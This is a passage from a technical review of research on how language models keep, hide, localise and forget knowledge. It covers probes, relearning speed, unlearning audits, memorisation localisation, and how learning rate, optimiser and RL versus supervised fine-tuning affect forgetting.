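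Luo and colleagues repeated the main measurements on natural language. They trained a transformer with 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French from sentence to sentence, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100. To test its representation of French, they compared its hidden states for real sentences with its hidden states for the same sentences with the words shuffled. The hidden states became much more alike only after about step 100, a sign that the model was losing the ability to represent French sentences as coherent text.

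The researchers also gave the model a French passage and measured how well it predicted the English sentence that followed. Before step 100, a relevant French passage helped about as much as a relevant English one. By the end of fine-tuning, the French passage gave almost no help, as in a model never trained on French. Behaviour also changed before representation when they fine-tuned on French alone, used English and Turkish, or trained without weight decay.

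The timing was very different from the grammar experiment. French began to deteriorate after only a thousandth as many fine-tuning steps as pretraining steps. At the learning rate used, 0.00006, a thousand steps of pure noise would move a weight by only about 0.002, while a steady gradient could move it by 0.06. Luo and colleagues report comparing learning rates only for the grammar, so a steady conflict between the two languages may have damaged the French before noise could.

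There is little evidence from larger models. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on Python code rewritten in a single style of indentation or string formatting. They report a similar separation between behaviour and representation only "in limited cases".

### What another prompt can show

A prompt that restores an answer is good evidence that the knowledge is still stored, but a prompt that fails to restore it is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. Luo and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, and let them complete it. The completions rarely used deleted rules, but most of them fitted the first half, so the models must have been able to interpret it. Many completions stopped fitting only much later in fine-tuning. Someone who checked only whether the completions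 used the deleted rules would have declared those rules lost far too early.

### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's hidden states while the model's weights stay fixed. Because the probe is trained, it might learn the information from its own training examples. Luo and colleagues avoided this by training their probe only on sequences with kept rules and testing it on sequences with deleted rules. High accuracy then meant the model still represented both kinds of rules in the same way.

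Probes often find knowledge that a model's answers don't show. In *Inside-Out* (2025), a probe that judged whether answers were correct revealed on average 40 per cent more knowledge in three language models than measures based on output probabilities. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model answered a question wrongly, a probe of its final layer could still identify the right answer 74 per cent of the time.

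A model may be unable to use information that a probe can recover. Suppose a fact affects only the second coordinate of a hidden state, and the output layer uses only the first. The fact then can't influence the answer, even though a probe can recover it from the second coordinate.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features a probe uses to detect truth also affect a model's answers. They split the hidden states of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model into thousands of features as it judged statements true or false. They then ranked the features by their weight in a truth probe and by their estimated effect on the model's answer, and the two rankings had little in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for 16 that ranked high only for the probe and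 1 per cent for 16 random ones. The probe-only features therefore had some effect, but a smaller one. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in Qwen3 14B. A linear method could often recover which broader category a concept belonged to, but changing the hidden states along the directions it found had only a weak effect on the model's output.

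A positive probe result therefore shows that information has survived, but an intervention is needed to show that the model uses it. Luo and colleagues' prediction test comes closer to showing this, because the model itself had to interpret the deleted rules to predict well. A negative probe result doesn't prove that the information was erased, since it may be in another layer or in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

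### What relearning speed can show

If a model relearns something faster than a model that never knew it, some of the old knowledge probably remains. In the English–French experiment, a model fine-tuned on only English for 100 steps recovered French almost immediately when it trained on both languages again. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed almost as much training as a model that had only ever seen English. That English-only model learned French faster than a model with random weights. If the fine-tuned model had been compared with random weights instead, the part of its advantage that came from knowing English would have looked like memory of French.

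For a single fact, the comparison has to be even closer, because a model can learn faster just from being familiar with a name, an answer or a style of question. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught invented facts, such as which element belongs to a made-up name, to a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights. For control facts, the model saw the name and the answer equally often but never together. All models then trained on the same stream of other new facts before relearning began.

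At a checkpoint where the model had partly forgotten the facts, it relearned them faster than it learned the control facts. It needed about 0.7 fewer updates, or 18 per cent of the roughly four needed to teach a completely new fact. There was no such advantage for facts where the model had first learned a wrong answer, so practice with the question alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The model still slightly favoured the correct answers before relearning, which might have given it a head start, but the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this. The advantage also stayed about the same from step 50 to step 250 of the stream, while the model's preference for the correct answers fell and partly recovered. Zhou could nearly eliminate this preference only with training that ruined the model, so the result applies to partial forgetting.

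Relearning can slow down before knowledge is lost. When Luo and colleagues retrained their grammar models on the full set of rules, models that had been fine-tuned for longer took longer to relearn the deleted rules. This slowdown began while the probe was still almost perfectly accurate, because fine-tuning had kept making the deleted rules less probable and retraining had to reverse that first. After the rules were suppressed but before their representation was lost, models still relearned rules at the upper three levels faster than a new model learned them. By the end of fine-tuning, they were faster than a new model only at the top level and slower at the others. These results come from a single run.

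### Tests on models with known contents

Fine-tuning a model to remove particular knowledge, a practice called unlearning, often only suppresses that knowledge. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that linear classifiers could still recover supposedly forgotten information from the model's hidden states. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues found that unlearning mainly changed the later layers and left the early and middle ones largely intact.

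In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) checked tests for hidden knowledge on models known to have or lack specific facts. He taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then trained some copies to stop giving the answers. He froze the lower layers of these copies during that training, so the facts had to remain there. For comparison, he trained other models without showing them those facts. On a scale where 0.5 means a test can't tell the two kinds of model apart and 1 means it always can, tests based on the models' answers scored between 0.51 and 0.58, even with reworded questions. Tests based on probes, readings from the middle layers and relearning speed scored between 0.65 and 1.00.

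The tests gave conflicting results when Kaleem applied them to models that had undergone standard unlearning. Probes recovered little more from these models than from the never-taught ones, but the unlearned models relearned the facts faster. He suggests that their weights may have stayed close to a setting that encodes the facts, even though a linear probe can no longer read them from the hidden states. He measured relearning in only one never-taught model, so the size of the difference in relearning speed is uncertain.

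The unlearned models also gave the correct cities a much lower probability than the never-taught models did. Some of this was general damage, because probabilities also fell for people no model had learned about, though by less than for the unlearned facts. Erasing a fact should return its probability to the never-taught level, so a probability far below that points to suppression.

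## Whether a memory sits in particular weights

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that it is generally impossible to point to the particular weights in a language model that hold a text, the way one can point to the bits that hold a text file on a computer. If a memory did occupy a few weights, researchers could watch them during training and shield them from later updates. Protecting a memory that is spread over the network would mean restricting almost every update.

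By the outer-product rule, a training step on a text changes every linear layer that the text passes through, which gives some reason to expect a memory of the text to be spread across layers. But the changes are larger in some layers than in others, and later updates may erase some and leave others intact.

### Early searches

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million weights in 12 layers. They compared 442 paragraphs that the model could continue word for word for 50 tokens with 12,422 that it could continue for at most ten. Gradients were larger overall for the paragraphs it hadn't memorised, as expected from their higher loss, but for the memorised ones, more of the gradient fell in the lower layers.

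One attention head in a low layer stood out. It attended mostly to the rarest words in the prompt, with a correlation of −0.97 between a word's frequency rank and the attention it received. In one paragraph, replacing one such word, "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation, cut the exact match from 50 tokens to five. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may look up a paragraph by its rare words. If so, the head would help find the memory, which could itself be stored in other weights.

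The researchers also trained the model to unlearn the memorised paragraphs while keeping its predictions on others. Ten steps on all the weights reduced the average exact match from 50 tokens to 26.9. Training only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the largest gradients reduced it to 26.8, while training a random 0.1 per cent left it at 49.8.

Much of this effect comes from how the weights were selected, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the memories sit in those weights. Adam moves each weight by roughly the same distance, so by the dot-product rule the weights with the largest gradients change the loss most, wherever the memory is stored. Stoehr and colleagues themselves conclude that memorisation is spread over many components. Eichin and colleagues found a similar head in Pythia models of up to one billion weights, but not in larger ones.

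### Do the search methods find what they claim to find?

Nobody knows where a model stored a text during pretraining, so it is hard to check whether a search method has found the right place. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They took 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a random 1 per cent (or 0.1 per cent) of the neurons in the feed-forward layers and trained only the outgoing weights of those neurons until the model had memorized the sentence almost perfectly. They then tested whether five methods could find those neurons.

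In Pythia with 6.9 billion weights, when each method could name 1 per cent of all neurons, the best found 40 per cent of the chosen neurons and the weakest found 8 per cent. Random guessing would find 1 per cent. The two best methods both came from network pruning, which looks for parts a network can do without. Every method did better than random guessing, but at that limit even the best missed most of the chosen neurons.

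A second test used about 500 texts that the model had memorised in pretraining. The researchers switched off the neurons that a method had picked for one text, then checked whether the model forgot that text and still remembered the others. Switching off 0.5 per cent of the neurons made the model forget 58 per cent of the target text's tokens on average, but it also damaged other memorised texts. Chance overlap is unlikely to explain this damage, since two random sets of that size would share only one in 200 of their neurons. Some of the neurons probably help with recitation in general. The researchers left the lowest layer out of the test because switching off neurons there harmed all memorised texts.

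Chang, Thomason and Jia switched neurons off instead of retraining them because of earlier work by Hase and colleagues. That work argued that successfully editing a fact is weak evidence of where the model stores it, because gradient training can change an answer by adjusting weights in many different places.

### Why repeated text mixes with general ability

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, argue that ordinary training does not confine a memory to a distinct part of the model. They trained a small model on 20,000 simple children's stories plus 100 more that appeared 128 times each. In a second version, the repeated items were stories with strings of random tokens attached. They then used two methods to find the neurons responsible for the repeated material and switched those neurons off.

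Removing the random strings damaged the model's predictions on new stories less than removing the repeated stories did. One method removed the random strings very effectively with little damage, but it worked less well on the repeated stories. During training, the losses on repeated and new stories fell together, so the model did not memorise in a separate phase.

A single linear layer shows why deleting particular weights can remove the memory of a random string more completely than the memory of a natural story. Suppose the first input coordinate carries features common to many stories and the second carries something unique to one text. A story might have the input (0.9, 0.44), and a random string (0.3, 0.95). A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to its input, and the layer multiplies that change by the input again to produce the output. The shared coordinate therefore carries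 81 per cent of the correction for the story but 9 per cent for the string. Deleting the unique part would remove most of the memory of the string but only about a fifth of the memory of the story. Ghosal and colleagues prove a related result for a two-layer linear network. Under their assumptions, gradient descent with very small steps does not reach the solution that keeps the memory in its own separate directions, because it favours solutions with small weights.

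The researchers tried to force the separation by masking gradients. They divided the neurons of each feed-forward layer into two groups, so that the repeated stories updated only the "memorisation" neurons and all other stories updated only the "general" neurons. This failed in two ways. The model learned more slowly, since the general neurons never learned from the repeated stories. Switching off the memorisation neurons after training also worsened its predictions on new stories, and this effect grew as training went on. The two groups had come to depend on each other because the memorisation neurons were active on every text, and the general neurons had learned to correct whatever error the memorisation neurons left.

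### Neurons reserved for particular texts

Ghosal and colleagues' own method gives every text an identifying number. In each feed-forward layer, 70 per cent of the neurons are active for all texts. The other 30 per cent form a pool of "memorisation sinks", and a text's number determines which of them switch on for that text. In the main experiment, each text used three tenths of the sinks, the same ones every time it appeared. There are far fewer sinks than texts, so texts share sinks, but any two texts have only some in common. After training, the researchers switch off the whole pool.

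The researchers rely on forgetting to keep the shared neurons from memorising a text, because nothing else in the design prevents it. Information that helps to predict many texts is reinforced by all of them, while information specific to one text fades as the model trains on others. Training on any other text can cause this fading in the shared neurons, but a sink changes only when the model trains on a text that uses it, so it keeps more of this specific information.

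A simple calculation shows how this could move a memory. Suppose that each appearance of a text restores the memory to a full strength of 1, with half of the missing part written to shared neurons and half to sinks. Between appearances, the shared neurons keep 20 per cent of what they hold and the sinks keep 80 per cent. Eventually, after each appearance, the shared neurons hold 0.2 of the memory and the sinks hold 0.8, even though each update is split equally between them. Each appearance then restores only 0.32 of the memory, compared with 0.8 if all the neurons lost it as quickly as the shared ones.

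The experiments agree with this qualitatively. When one story came up every 40 steps, an ordinary model kept partly forgetting and relearning it late into training, while a model with sinks had a lower loss that fluctuated less. In the experiment with 100 repeated stories, an ordinary model's loss on them fell almost to zero. When the sinks were switched off in a model trained with them, its loss on those stories was about two thirds of the level in a model that had never memorised them, and its predictions on new stories were about as good as after ordinary training. Late in training, the loss on the repeated stories with the sinks off began to rise, as if the shared neurons were losing what they had stored early on.

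The method depends on protection from interference and on consistent numbering. It failed when each text used 70 per cent of the pool. It still worked when up to 10 per cent of the appearances of repeated texts had wrong numbers, but not when half did.

Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on one and two billion tokens, mostly general web text with a small share of repeated stories. Switching off the sinks closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The models then predicted new stories at least as well as a model trained on each story only once. But the larger model was trained on little more than one token per weight, compared with the usual 20, so interference had much less time to act than in full pretraining. Developers would also have to recognise repeated texts in advance.

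### Directions that look flat on average

A memory could also be concentrated in directions that combine many weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions. Curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. A small movement raises the loss a lot in a sharply curved direction but barely changes it in a flat one.

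Earlier studies found that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved, because small changes to the weights disrupt the recitation. But when the loss is averaged over many texts, directions that only one text uses look flatter than directions that many texts share. Suppose that each of 1,000 texts has a curvature of 100 in a direction no other text uses, and that all of them have a curvature of 5 in one shared direction. The average curvature is only 0.1 in each private direction, a fiftieth of that in the shared one.

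Computing the full curvature is impossible for a large model, because it has an entry for every pair of weights. The researchers used an approximation called K-FAC, which works on one weight matrix at a time. With $k$ for the layer's input and $\delta$ for its output error, as before, the average curvature along an outer product $u v^\top$ of two unit vectors is roughly

$$h(u,v)\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot\delta)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot k)^2\big]$$

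where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text sample. A direction is flat if inputs rarely point along $v$ or errors rarely point along $u$. The researchers wrote each matrix as a weighted sum of such outer products, ranked them by curvature, kept the most curved ones until they accounted for 60 per cent of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2, a model with seven billion weights.

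Before the edit, the model recited almost all of a set of memorised passages from its training data. Afterwards it recited 3.4 per cent of them exactly, and 16.1 per cent of a separate set of famous quotations. A rival method, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove, did nearly as well on passages like its examples (6.0 per cent), but the model still recited 60 per cent of the quotations. The rival method damaged the prediction of ordinary text slightly more than the edit did, so general damage of that size is not enough to stop recitation.

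The role of curvature is less certain. Deleting the smallest singular components of the matrices worked about as well in this model, and it requires no data or estimate of curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two sets of directions largely overlap. The separation between memorised passages and other text is also only partial. At the input to one late layer, memorised passages activated the flatter half of the directions only 23 per cent more strongly than other text did.

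The edit affected other abilities very unevenly:

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same working as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also reduced accuracy more on rarer facts. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 per cent, while accuracy on the most common kinds of fact hardly changed. This fits the averaging argument, since few texts use the directions that the model needs for a rare fact. The effect on arithmetic is harder to interpret, because the model may have memorised many sums or may calculate them with precise machinery that little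 other text needs.

The separation was cleaner in an image classifier the researchers had trained with random labels on a tenth of the pictures. The edit cut recall of the wrong labels from 82 to 3.5 per cent, and the classifier then gave the true label for two thirds of those pictures. Like the random strings in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment, random labels have no support elsewhere in the data.

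Even so, the edit probably hides some memories without erasing them. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompt, the edited model reproduced an average of 13.3 tokens verbatim, up from 6.6. They don't claim to have fully removed the memories, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

### Word associations and facts

A model may store different parts of its information about a fact in different places. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, distinguish learning that two names tend to appear together from learning how they are related. They fine-tuned language models on invented facts, such as the capital of a made-up country, using two kinds of text. One stated each fact directly. The other assigned a colour to each of several cities, then gave only the capital's colour, so the right city appeared with the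 country no more often than the wrong ones.

After training on direct statements, Llama 3 with eight billion weights gave the city's name almost exactly the same probability after "the capital is not" as after "the capital is". It answered simple questions perfectly but got only 58 per cent of multiple-choice questions right, and 39 per cent of questions that required combining two facts. After training on the indirect text, it got 99 per cent of the multiple-choice questions and 93 per cent of the two-fact questions right.

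The researchers then restored the weights to their values from before fine-tuning, one layer after another. In the model trained on direct statements, simple answers depended mainly on changes in the middle layers. Multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third of the layers, whichever text the model had trained on. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers hold the word associations and the lower layers hold the usable facts.

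A model learns word associations quickly, and they lower the loss by themselves, which leaves little gradient for learning the fact properly. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on direct statements, reset the upper two thirds of the layers, and fine-tuned it again. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 58 to 71 per cent, and accuracy on combined facts rose from 39 to 51 per cent. On real facts recently added to Wikipedia, accuracy on questions that combine several facts rose from 61 to 66 per cent. The gain alone does not prove that the upper layers held the associations, because resetting other layers would also have raised the loss and restarted learning.

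Training only the lowest third of the layers from the start brought no consistent benefit. Zhang and colleagues think the model learned the word associations in those layers instead. If they are right, where a model stores this kind of knowledge depends partly on which weights training can change.

### What a deletion can show

As with Eichin and colleagues' experiments, deleting weights can show that recall needs them, but not that the memory is stored only there. Suppose recall depends on the product of two weights in successive layers, with values 2 and 3. Setting either one to zero reduces the product from 6 to 0, so a researcher who tests only one of the layers will place the memory in that layer, whichever it is. Deletion can also miss weights that contribute to recall. If a model has two mechanisms that can each produce the text, deleting one changes nothing, which may be why no single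 head was decisive in the larger Pythia models.

Where researchers search therefore affects where they find memorised text. Chang, Thomason and Jia searched only feed-forward neurons, and Dentan and colleagues examined only attention. Merullo and colleagues edited late layers because a search had shown that edits there suppressed recitation with limited damage, whereas Stoehr and colleagues looked for large gradients and found them in early layers. These results are compatible, since the model uses both early and late layers to recite a text, but they make it hard to believe that a typical memorised text is stored in one small set of weights.

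Researchers also can learn little about how a memory formed from its location in a finished model. The first gradient updates may have stored most of it there, or they may have stored it in many places and later updates erased the other copies. Ghosal and colleagues' sinks show that the second process can work, at least when the design protects some neurons. To tell which happens in ordinary training, researchers could insert a text at a known step, save the change it causes in each layer, and subtract that change from one layer at a time at later checkpoints. If the same layers matter for recall at every checkpoint, the first updates determined the location, whereas a shift between layers would mean that later training did.

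Knowing which weights hold a memory may not be enough to protect it. Models fine-tuned with LoRA forget even though their original weights stay fixed. Similarly, freezing only the few weights that recall depends on would still allow changes elsewhere in the network to disrupt the memory.

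## Whether the training recipe decides what is kept

Even if developers can't protect a memory by freezing the weights that hold it, they can change how the model trains. Their choice of learning rate, optimiser and text source can have large effects. But most research on these choices measures average benchmark scores, so it shows more about general abilities than about individual facts.

### Longer pretraining and fragile models

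Longer training can make a model hold its knowledge less firmly. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found cases of this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about one billion weights, to follow instructions, choosing the learning rate that worked best for each. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints that had trained for longer were always better. Afterwards, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did about 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on a test of school science. Its overall performance fell to that of a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

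The researchers did not find this "catastrophic overtraining" in a model with seven billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger model may not have been trained for long enough to show the effect.

To look for the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to those models. Even with the best learning rate for each task, more pretraining eventually left the 30-million-weight model worse at predicting ordinary web text after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks.

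The researchers explain this with a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Let the network have width $d$, and add noise with standard deviation $\gamma$ to every weight after training. Learning one more feature, of strength $\sigma$, then changes the noisy network's expected loss by

$$\Delta \tilde L \;\ge\; (2d\gamma^2-\sigma)\,\sigma$$

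with equality if the two layers share the feature's strength evenly. The $-\sigma^2$ is the benefit of knowing the feature. The other term arises because the new feature gives the noise another way to do harm. With a width of 100 and noise of 0.1, $2d\gamma^2$ is 2. Learning a feature of strength 3 lowers the noisy loss by 3, but learning one of strength 1 raises it by 1. Late in training only weak features remain, so further training makes the noisy network worse.

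### Whether the learning rate explains the fragility

The later OLMo checkpoints had trained on more tokens, but they had also reached a lower learning rate, because developers usually reduce the rate as pretraining goes on. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the fragility to this reduction.

Their argument rests on sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. For a single weight with loss $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$, a gradient step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight by $1-\eta h$. If $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and training can't settle there. A high learning rate therefore keeps a model out of sharply curved regions. Cutting the rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the limit on $h$ from 200 to 2,000. A sharper model also forgets more when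 later updates move its weights.

This limit is exact only for plain gradient descent on a simple loss, so Rofin and colleagues checked the idea on five released models. They estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, had trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and a falling rate near the end. Their sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. When the researchers fine-tuned successive SmolLM3 checkpoints at a high learning rate, forgetting jumped for checkpoints saved after that same point.

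The timing suggests that the falling learning rate caused the fragility, although Rofin and colleagues say they cannot claim causality. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) comes closer to showing a causal link because it describes experiments that changed the pretraining procedure. Models pretrained with a higher peak learning rate had a better trade-off between learning code and forgetting earlier text, even when the higher rate made the pretrained model slightly worse. In a model with 60 million weights, an optimiser that favours flatter regions of the loss also delayed the start of overtraining.

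Factors other than the final learning rate may also make models more fragile. Springer and colleagues reduced the learning rate to zero in every run of their small models, so the final rates were equal, and longer training still made the models more fragile. A longer run also spends more steps at each low rate, so it may have more time to reach sharp regions. The number of tokens could also matter by itself, as the linear network suggests. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but the SmolLM3 result makes it unlikely that more tokens always make a model noticeably more fragile.

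### The learning rate in fine-tuning

A low learning rate late in pretraining seems to make a model easier to damage, but a low rate in fine-tuning usually does less damage. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with one billion weights on conversations at a range of learning rates. They compared the models at equal loss on the conversations, so the low-rate models had not simply learned less. The models trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their hidden states had turned further from their original directions.

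The researchers found the reason by examining individual steps. Larger steps turned the hidden states proportionally further, but their effect on the loss grew less than proportionally. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 0.09 and turns the hidden states by one unit, and a step twice as large lowers the loss by 0.16 and turns them by two units. Lowering the loss by 1.44 then takes 16 small steps or nine large ones. If the turns add up, the small steps turn the hidden states by 16 units in total and the large ones by 18.

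In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested low learning rates on two tasks: calculating medical scores from patient notes and judging how well products match a shopper's search. A rate of 0.000001 generally gave about the same accuracy on these tasks as far higher rates did, with much less damage to mathematics, coding and instruction following. Many earlier studies that reported severe forgetting had used rates 5 to 20 times as high as 0.000001.

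They also derive a bound on the damage. If fine-tuning must lower the loss on the new task by $\Delta$, the loss on the old text rises by at most

$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of each step's change to the model's predictions, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. The first term doesn't contain $\lambda$, so even very small steps do not guarantee that nothing is forgotten. Both constants grow with the size of the updates on tokens to which the model gives a low probability. This may explain why the models tolerated higher rates on the shopping task when the answers contained only a label, since a written explanation has more tokens that the model finds surprising.

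Lin and colleagues therefore tried giving less weight to surprising tokens. Across three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, this raised the average general score from 69.2 to 71.7 per cent but lowered the average score on the medical task from 53.4 to 50.1. The method seems to shift the balance between old and new abilities more than it improves both.

A lower learning rate does not always reduce forgetting. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compares two rates for training a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights to reason step by step. After one pass through the data, the model's instruction-following score had dropped from 64 to 54 per cent at a rate of 0.00005, and to 41 per cent at 0.00001. The model trained at the lower rate had also learned less of the new skill, so the two were at different stages of training. After a second pass, it scored 89 per cent on one of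 the reasoning tests, close to the other model's 91, but its instruction-following score was still only 42. However, both rates are high by Lin and colleagues' standards.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* shows that how much a model forgets depends heavily on how researchers choose the training settings. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to use software tools under many combinations of learning rate and batch size. The setting that scored highest on the new task caused severe forgetting. A setting with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use but retained 9.27 points more on a set of older abilities. On a chemistry task, choosing settings by the new-task score alone raised that score by 2.2 points but lowered scores elsewhere by 7.1 points.

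The researchers also looked for a warning sign in the training runs, but neither the loss on the new task nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished the runs that forgot severely from the others. This suggests that moving the weights further is not the only way higher learning rates do harm. The direction of the movement probably matters too, as the dot-product rule predicts.

### Adam, Muon and rare facts

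The choice of optimiser affects how much a model learns from a fact it rarely sees. Each fact counts towards the average loss in proportion to how often it appears. If one fact makes up 90 per cent of the examples and another 10 per cent, the first fact's average gradient is initially nine times as strong. In practice, a rare fact is also absent from most batches.

Adam can partly correct for this imbalance. If a weight has a gradient in only one step out of 1,000, its long-run average squared gradient is a thousandth of the value in that step. Adam divides by the square root of this average, so the step is about 32 times as large as for a weight with a steady gradient. But the correction works only if common text makes little use of the weights involved in the rare fact. Otherwise, their average squared gradient is already large.

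Muon, an optimiser that Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, rescales a weight matrix as a whole. It first writes the running average of the matrix's gradients as a sum of singular components, $\sum_i s_i u_i v_i^\top$, where $s_i$ is the size of each component and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are unit vectors. It then gives every component with a nonzero size the same strength:

$$\Delta W = -\eta\sum_i u_i v_i^\top$$

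Two facts in a linear layer show the difference. Suppose that the first fact has $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ as both its key and its value, that the second has $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ as both, and that the first makes up 90 per cent of the examples. If the weights start at zero and the loss is half the squared error, the negative gradient is

$$0.9\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+0.1\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.4\\0.4&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

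The first step of each optimiser turns this into a different update:

| Optimiser | Direction of the update | Output for the common fact | Output for the rare fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | The matrix above | 0.9 times its value | 0.1 times its value |
| Adam | All four entries equal to 1 | 2 times its value | 0 |
| Muon | 1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | 1 times its value | 1 times its value |

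On its first step, Adam keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, which erases the rare fact's contribution. If the keys and values had been $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ instead, the facts would have used separate weights, and Adam would have treated them equally.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for perpendicular keys and values in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*. With Muon, when the probability of the best-learned fact gets close to 1, that of the worst-learned fact is almost as high, regardless of how often each appears. With a simplified Adam that uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, the result depends on how the keys and values are arranged. In an unfavourable arrangement, the probability of the worst-learned fact shrinks toward zero as the number of facts grows.

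They then tested the optimisers on a model with 160 million weights and biographies of more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. All the optimisers taught the model about the people who appeared often. For those who appeared rarely, Muon did much better than Adam, and Adam did better than plain gradient descent with momentum. Most of Muon's advantage came from using it on the feed-forward layers and the attention weights that carry content between positions. Using it on the weights that decide where attention goes contributed little. The pattern was similar on ordinary web text, where using Muon only on the feed-forward and content-carrying weights gave 94 per cent of the improvement in loss.

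This is evidence about specific facts, but mainly about learning them rather than retaining them. The rare people kept reappearing throughout training, so a higher score could mean that the model learned more from each appearance, forgot less between appearances, or both. Muon might make a fact harder to retain once it stops appearing. It strengthens the weak components of every update, so unrelated text could disturb directions that Adam would have left almost unchanged. Researchers could test this by removing the rare biographies partway through training and tracking their probabilities under each optimiser.

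### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce answers written by someone else, while reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and makes those that earn a high reward more probable. Several studies in 2025 reported that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning for a similar gain on the new task.

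*RL's Razor* (2025) attributes the difference to how far the model's predictions move. It measures this as the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, which some replay methods also penalise, but calculates it on the new task. On an artificial task with handwritten digits, forgetting plotted against this divergence followed the same curve for both kinds of training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, the divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in forgetting.

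Reinforcement learning may keep the divergence small because a task often has several acceptable answers. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.5, one right answer 0.4 and another right answer 0.1. Rewarding both right answers equally might change the probabilities to 0.01, 0.79 and 0.20, which keeps the right answers in nearly their original proportion. Supervised training on examples that always use the less likely right answer might change them to 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. Both models are right 99 per cent of the time, but the divergence from the original is about 1.6 nats after reinforcement learning and 3.2 after supervised training.

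If this explanation is correct, a model should also forget little under supervised training when the examples stay close to what the original model would produce. *RL's Razor* tests this by using supervised training on correct answers constructed to require the smallest divergence from the original model. The resulting model balanced accuracy and forgetting better than one trained with reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the experiment changed the distribution of answers directly.

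The link between divergence and forgetting is weaker in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, led to less divergence and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. But across all its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between the two was only 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27 per cent of the variance in forgetting. Some runs with a larger divergence forgot less. Each divergence estimate used only 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the correlation. Divergence was also measured on the new task, which doesn't reveal how predictions on old tasks changed, so two models with the same divergence could have forgotten different amounts.

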